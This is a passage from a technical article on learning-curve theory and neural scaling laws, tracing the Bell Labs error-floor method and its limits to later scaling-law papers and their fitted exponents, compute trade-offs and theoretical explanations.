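The method needs a training error that is above zero and clearly below the test error. If the network fits every training example, the training error is zero, so the sum and the difference of the two errors both equal the test error. Half the sum, which should equal the floor, is then half the test error. If the true floor is 5% and such a network has a test error of 8%, the method would put the floor at 4%. A careful experimenter would notice the problem, because the sum would keep falling as m increased instead of staying constant.

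In a follow-up paper, *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, Cortes, Jackel and Chiang averaged the training and test errors only above a critical training-set size, where the network can no longer fit every example. For a large single unit with N weights and labels set by coin toss, this size is the Gardner capacity, about 2N examples. A larger network needs more data before the method applies, and a network that always has enough weights to memorize its data never reaches the critical size.

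The method also fails if the network sees each example only once. The training error is then usually recorded on each example just before the network learns from it. The example is still new at that point, so the training error is almost the same as the test error, and a log-log plot of their difference shows mostly noise. Their sum doesn't help either, because it is about twice the test error and falls as training continues. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky studied this kind of training, in which the number of examples is also the training time, in *On-line Learning of Dichotomies*. They found that the learning curve depends on how quickly the experimenter lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment.

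Even with a usable gap between the errors, the curve may not yet have reached its final power law. Müller and colleagues simulated learning curves in which the error fell faster than 1/m over the middle stretch. A line fitted to that stretch would be too steep and would predict too low an error for large training sets. Müller and colleagues warned that methods for choosing between models are likely to perform poorly if they assume a smooth learning curve.

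Biologists met a similar problem when they used such fits to plan how many cells to collect. *scClassify*, a method for identifying cell types whose paper cites Cortes and colleagues for its learning curves, fits one power law to small samples and another to large ones, because a single curve sometimes fitted small samples badly. More data can even make a network temporarily worse, which is called double descent. Mohr and van Rijn note that this effect contradicts all the usual learning-curve formulas, at least in the early part of the curve.

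### How much of the floor comes from the data?

The floor, a, has two possible sources. The network may be unable to represent the rule, in which case a larger network would help, or the data may be too noisy or incomplete for any classifier to do better. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang tried to tell these apart by estimating the floor for larger and larger networks. The estimate should fall until the network can represent the rule, then level off at the limit set by the data.

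The Bell Labs group applied this method to AT&T's long-distance lines. The company logged four measures of transmission errors, and the group used 21 days of these records to predict whether a line would have serious trouble in the following week. They had 16,325 examples from about 900 lines. Of these examples, 33.2% ended in trouble, so always guessing "no trouble" would be wrong about 33% of the time. They trained on 14,512 examples and tested on the other 1,813, with no line in both sets.

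A linear classifier had a training error of 28% and a test error of 32%, so its estimated error with unlimited data was about 30%, the average of the two. Among networks with 3 to 40 hidden units, the one with 5 had the lowest test error, 29%. Larger networks did worse on the test set as they memorized more of the training set, but the average of their training and test errors leveled off at about 24% with 30 hidden units. A classifier that gives each case the label of the most similar stored prototype leveled off at 25%. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang conjectured that no classifier could be right more than about 75% of the time on this task, however much data it had.

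The agreement between two different kinds of classifier supports this estimate. But the estimate comes from a single training-set size, so it depends on the training and test errors being equally far from the floor, and the group did not check this by varying that size. The average also cannot stay level indefinitely as the network grows, because a large enough network would fit all 14,512 examples, and the average would then drop to half the test error however noisy the data were.

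The limit also applies only to the inputs they used. The original records covered 15-minute periods, but the experiments used daily averages, and the finer records may contain warning signs that are lost in the averages.

Cortes and Jackel patented the procedure as *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*. In the preferred version, the user doubles the size of the classifier until two successive estimates of the floor differ by no more than 5 to 10%. They acknowledged that the floor can level off several times as the classifier grows, which could make the user stop too early, but they considered this rare.

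Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, took up the same problem for users who expect high accuracy from noisy data. Their system, Snoopy, estimates the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a task, so users can check whether their goal is realistic before they build a model.

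## How do the scaling-law papers cite this work, and where do their results differ from it?

Almost 25 years after the Bell Labs paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, measured learning curves for far larger networks, some with more than 100 million weights. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports power laws in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, with most exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. The group cited the physicists' theory as unable to explain these values.

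### The citation record

Hestness and colleagues cited the 1992 paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, three papers by Amari and co-authors, and Haussler and colleagues' *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. They simplified this literature to the prediction that the exponent c should usually be 1/2 or 1. They grouped Haussler and colleagues' paper with the VC bounds, although the paper contains a proof that neither value is universal.

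The list omits the Bell Labs paper, which is closer to what the Baidu group did. Both groups trained networks on subsets of a large dataset and fitted power laws to the errors. Hestness and colleagues name a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill as the earlier work with a similar method. Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using parts of a billion-word collection of text.

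Two further papers cite none of the 1990s work. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted one formula to the effects of data and network size together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for language models at OpenAI and added training compute. They cite two papers from 2001 as early work, Banko and Brill's and one by Joshua Goodman. They also hoped for a theory that would explain their results, "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby had published *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* 28 years earlier, though the inputs they considered had none of the structure of language.

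Some later papers do credit the Bell Labs paper. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues call it the first, to their knowledge, to model a multilayer network's error as a power law plus a constant. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov put it first in their list of papers on the subject. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also cites it. But in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), Yan, Wei and colleagues still begin their history with the Baidu paper.

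Hestness and colleagues cite the physicists' 1992 paper but not the Bell Labs engineers' paper, while Barkeshli and colleagues do the reverse, even though the Bell Labs group had based its method on the 1992 theory. Viering and Loog go back further than any of these papers, tracing the theoretical study of learning curves to at least 1965.

### Comparing the exponents

The theory and experiments of the early 1990s kept the network fixed and measured the error above a floor. Most of the later exponents come from networks that grow with the data, and from fits with no floor. The closest match to the older work is one of the translation experiments by Hestness and colleagues, who trained networks of 17 million and 48 million weights to translate German into English. They recorded how often the networks chose the wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and fitted a power law with a floor. The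 exponents were 0.36 and 0.30. Hestness and colleagues had expected 1/2, the value that Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto derived for networks that give definite answers when the labels are noisy.

Even this experiment does not quite test the theory, whose exponents apply when examples greatly outnumber weights. The full training set had about 130 million tokens in each language, which is fewer than 8 tokens per weight for the smaller network and fewer than 3 for the larger. Müller and colleagues' simulated network reached its final power law only at about 28 examples per weight. But that network's error fell at least as fast as 1/m before then, so a shortage of examples alone does not explain an exponent of 0.3.

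The Baidu group then chose the best network size for each training set, as practitioners do, and the exponent dropped to 0.128. With a fixed network, the fitted floor includes the error that only a larger network could remove. When the network grows with the training set, that error is part of the curve instead and falls slowly, so the exponent is smaller.

| Work | Task | Network | Floor in fit? | c | Data needed to halve the error (above any floor) |
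|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 theory | smooth network | fixed | yes | 1 | 2 times |
| Bell Labs, 1993 | digits | fixed | yes | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2.2 to 3.2 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | translation | 17 million weights | yes | 0.36 | 7 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | translation | 48 million weights | yes | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | translation | best size for each m | no | 0.128 | 225 times |
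| Hestness and colleagues | predicting words | best size for each m | no | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | predicting tokens | large | no | 0.095 | 1,500 times |

The last two rows report cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the network gives to the correct next word or token. The exponent can change with the measure, even for the same networks. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, Hestness and colleagues found c = 0.31 for how often the network's first guess was wrong and 0.49 for how often the right answer was missing from its first five guesses. They also proved that estimating a coin's bias by counting heads gives an average absolute error that falls with exponent 1/2. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the exponent for the same method is 1 if the measure is squared error or cross-entropy.

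With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data (2^(1/0.095)). The loss probably could not fall that far. Their formula gives a loss of about 2.1 at 23 billion tokens, their largest dataset, and half of that is well below 1.7, their rough estimate of the lowest possible loss on text.

### What happens when the fit has no floor

Leaving out the floor lowers the exponent. If error = a + b/m^c, the downward slope of the raw error on a log-log plot is

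c × (1 − a/error).

When half the error is floor, the plot therefore gives only half the true exponent.

The effect can be much larger than that. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training compute-optimal large language models*, in which they fitted language-model losses with a formula that has a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same formula to data that other researchers had extracted from the paper. For a network so large that its size no longer matters, their fit is approximately

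loss = 1.82 + 2,144/m^0.367,

with m in tokens. This gives a loss of 2.88 at 1 billion tokens, 2.27 at 10 billion and 2.01 at 100 billion. A straight line through the logarithms of the first two losses has an exponent of 0.10, and a line through the last two has 0.05. An exponent of 0.095 without a floor and one of 0.367 with a floor can therefore describe much the same curve over a limited range.

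When a fitted curve includes a floor, many pairs of a and c may fit equally well. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) fitted curves to the errors of an image classifier after up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents c from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly coincided over that range. The best fit had c = 0.24, but the curve with c = 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples. They recommend choosing the exponent whose curve best predicts larger runs held out of the fit.

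### Network size and compute

The Bell Labs group compared networks of different sizes, but fitted no law for how error depends on size. Rosenfeld and colleagues did so with a formula whose core is

error = a + A/N^α + B/m^β,

where N is the number of weights. For a fixed network, the floor is now a + A/N^α. The first part belongs to the data and the second to the network, the two sources that Cortes, Jackel and Chiang had tried to separate by training larger and larger networks. On ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their formula to networks up to 1/16 of full size, trained on up to 1/8 of the data. Its predictions for the larger combinations were off by 4.5% on average.

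Kaplan and colleagues found a separate power law for each resource, with exponents of 0.076 for weights, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute exponent means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. They also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more data, a problem that neither the 1992 theory nor the Bell Labs method addressed.

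The core formula gives the best way to split a fixed compute budget between weights (N) and data (m). Training compute is roughly proportional to N × m, so 1% more weights means 1% less data. Adding the weights lowers A/N^α by α percent of its value, and losing the data raises B/m^β by β percent. At the best split, these effects cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/m^β, a condition Rosenfeld and colleagues had already derived in 2019. The best N then grows as compute to the power β/(α + β).

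Kaplan and colleagues' measurements implied that 100 times the compute is best used with 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means about tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced much of this disagreement with small networks by changing which weights they counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small network. When Barkeshli and colleagues also left out these weights, the best number of weights grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. When they included the embedding weights, the best number of weights and amount of data grew almost equally.

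The 1992 theory also has the number of examples, m, growing in proportion to the number of weights, N, but this does not imply that larger networks do better. For a smooth network with a given error floor, the excess error is NT/(2m), so doubling the weights without adding examples doubles the excess error. The teacher in those calculations also has as many weights as the student, so a larger N makes the rule more complicated. A larger network could do better only if it had a lower floor, and the theory has no general formula for how the floor depends on N.

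Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with fewer tokens. They estimated that a network eight times as large needs only about five times as much data to avoid overfitting, so the ratio of data to network size, r = m/N, can fall as networks grow. Hoffmann and colleagues keep r constant, as the 1992 theory does, but they do so because it gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget.

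More recent work has questioned the fitted formulas. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate power law with a floor to Hoffmann and colleagues' data for each network size. These fits had about one-sixth the squared error of the joint formula, partly because they have many more parameters. The data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across networks and changed with the range of data in the fit.

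Yan and colleagues argue that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. They split cross-entropy into three parts and found that only one, which depends on how highly the model ranks the correct token, reliably follows a power law in model size. But across all 32 of their models, this part fitted a power law only slightly better than the whole loss did. A power law with a floor would also produce a slowdown.

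A power law with a floor does not describe other curves well. Caballero and colleagues join several power laws smoothly, so that the exponent can change at certain points and the error can rise for a while. The three-part learning curves that Müller and colleagues simulated in 1995 have this kind of shape. In a comparison of five formulas by Caballero and colleagues, their own gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks, against 4% for the power law with a floor that Bell Labs used. With enough segments, their formula could fit almost any smooth curve, so the extrapolations are better evidence for it than the fits.

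### Does a better network only shift the curve?

Hestness and colleagues reported that better architectures lowered the learning curve without making it steeper. For word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had nearly the same exponent. For character prediction, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% but raised the exponent c only from 0.094 to 0.095.

If two learning curves have the same exponent and no floor, the ratio of their errors is the same at every training-set size m, so the curves never cross. The network that does better on a small sample therefore also does better on the full dataset. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could search for good architectures on small datasets, provided these were large enough for error to follow the power law. Cortes and colleagues had warned against this practice in 1993 because learning curves can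 cross.

The two groups compared different kinds of curve. Each Bell Labs curve was for a network of fixed size and had its own error floor. Baidu's fixed-size networks behaved similarly. A speech recognizer with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the power law for longer. Picking the best size for each training set removes these floors, which are an obvious reason for the curves to cross.

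Ruling out a crossing also requires very precise exponents. If one network has a 1.5% lower loss than another but its exponent is smaller by 0.004, it loses its lead once the data has grown about 44-fold. Hestness and colleagues report exponents of 0.066 and 0.070 for their two kinds of word-prediction network, a difference of 0.004, and their training sets covered a 400-fold range. Caballero and colleagues say that the best methods at small scale are often not the best at larger scale, which is the Bell Labs group's reason for extrapolating.

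### Small exponents from the structure of data

The 1992 exponent of 1 survives in newer theory, but for networks of limited size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe a modern argument for c = 1 that, like the one for smooth networks, rests on how far a finite sample shifts the best setting of the weights. Kaplan and colleagues built the same exponent into their joint formula, which has the form

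loss = (A + B/m)^p,

where p is about 0.1 and A shrinks as the network grows. For a fixed network and large m, this is approximately A^p + pA^(p−1)B/m, a power law with a floor and c = 1. If the network is so large that A is negligible, the loss is (B/m)^p and the exponent is only 0.1. They chose this form partly so that the loss would have a 1/m term, so the exponent of 1 was an assumption and not something they measured. They thought that theory might explain the fixed-size case, but called the effect of data on very large networks "mysterious".

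The dimension of the data is one explanation for the small exponents. Suppose the inputs vary in d independent ways and a network handles a new case by comparing it with the nearest training examples. With m examples, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to 1/m^(1/d). If the error is proportional to this distance, then c = 1/d, and an exponent of 0.095 corresponds to about 10 dimensions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that arguments of this type give an exponent of order 1/d when the network is effectively infinite. This fits the observed exponents, which are well below 1 and stop depending on network size once the network is large enough.

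Another explanation changes the sum in the 1992 calculation, where the network has N directions to learn and each adds the same amount to the excess error. Suppose instead that the number of directions is unlimited but each matters less than the last, with the kth adding 1/k^(1+s) to the error until the network learns it. If m examples are enough to learn the first m directions, the remaining error is the sum of all later terms, which is about 1/(s × m^s). The exponent is then s, which depends on the data and can be arbitrarily small. The same sum applies if the terms are separate skills or facts whose frequency in text falls as a power law.

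Barkeshli and colleagues cite many papers that derive such results for linear models and for kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. Some of these papers use the physicists' old setup, in which a teacher labels the examples. For example, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020) compared kernel methods' learning curves on teacher-labeled examples with their curves on real data.

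Barkeshli and colleagues then tested whether the data has to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They made a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which most points have a similar number of links. They generated sequences by stepping at random from point to point along the links. Neither the frequencies of the points nor those of the steps follow a power law. They trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the networks used as language models, to predict the next point. The loss above the floor still fell as a power law in m, with an average exponent of 0.75. The best exponential fit had 24 times the squared error of the power-law fit.

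A power law is not very surprising here, because counting how often each point follows each other point gives an excess loss of about K/(2m), where K is the number of probabilities to estimate. This is Amari and Murata's N/(2m) for maximum likelihood, with K in place of N. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is closer to this classical value of 1 than to the exponents for language. The experiment therefore shows that a learning curve can follow a power law even when the data do not, but small exponents may still come from the structure of the data.

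Their other experiments somewhat support this second possibility. With similar two-layer networks, the data exponent was 0.55 for artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of neighboring tokens, about 0.47 for text generated by small transformers, and 0.41 for real text. These differences are modest compared with those between random graphs, where the exponent ranged from 0.68 on a graph of 1,000 points to 1.36 on one of 50,000.
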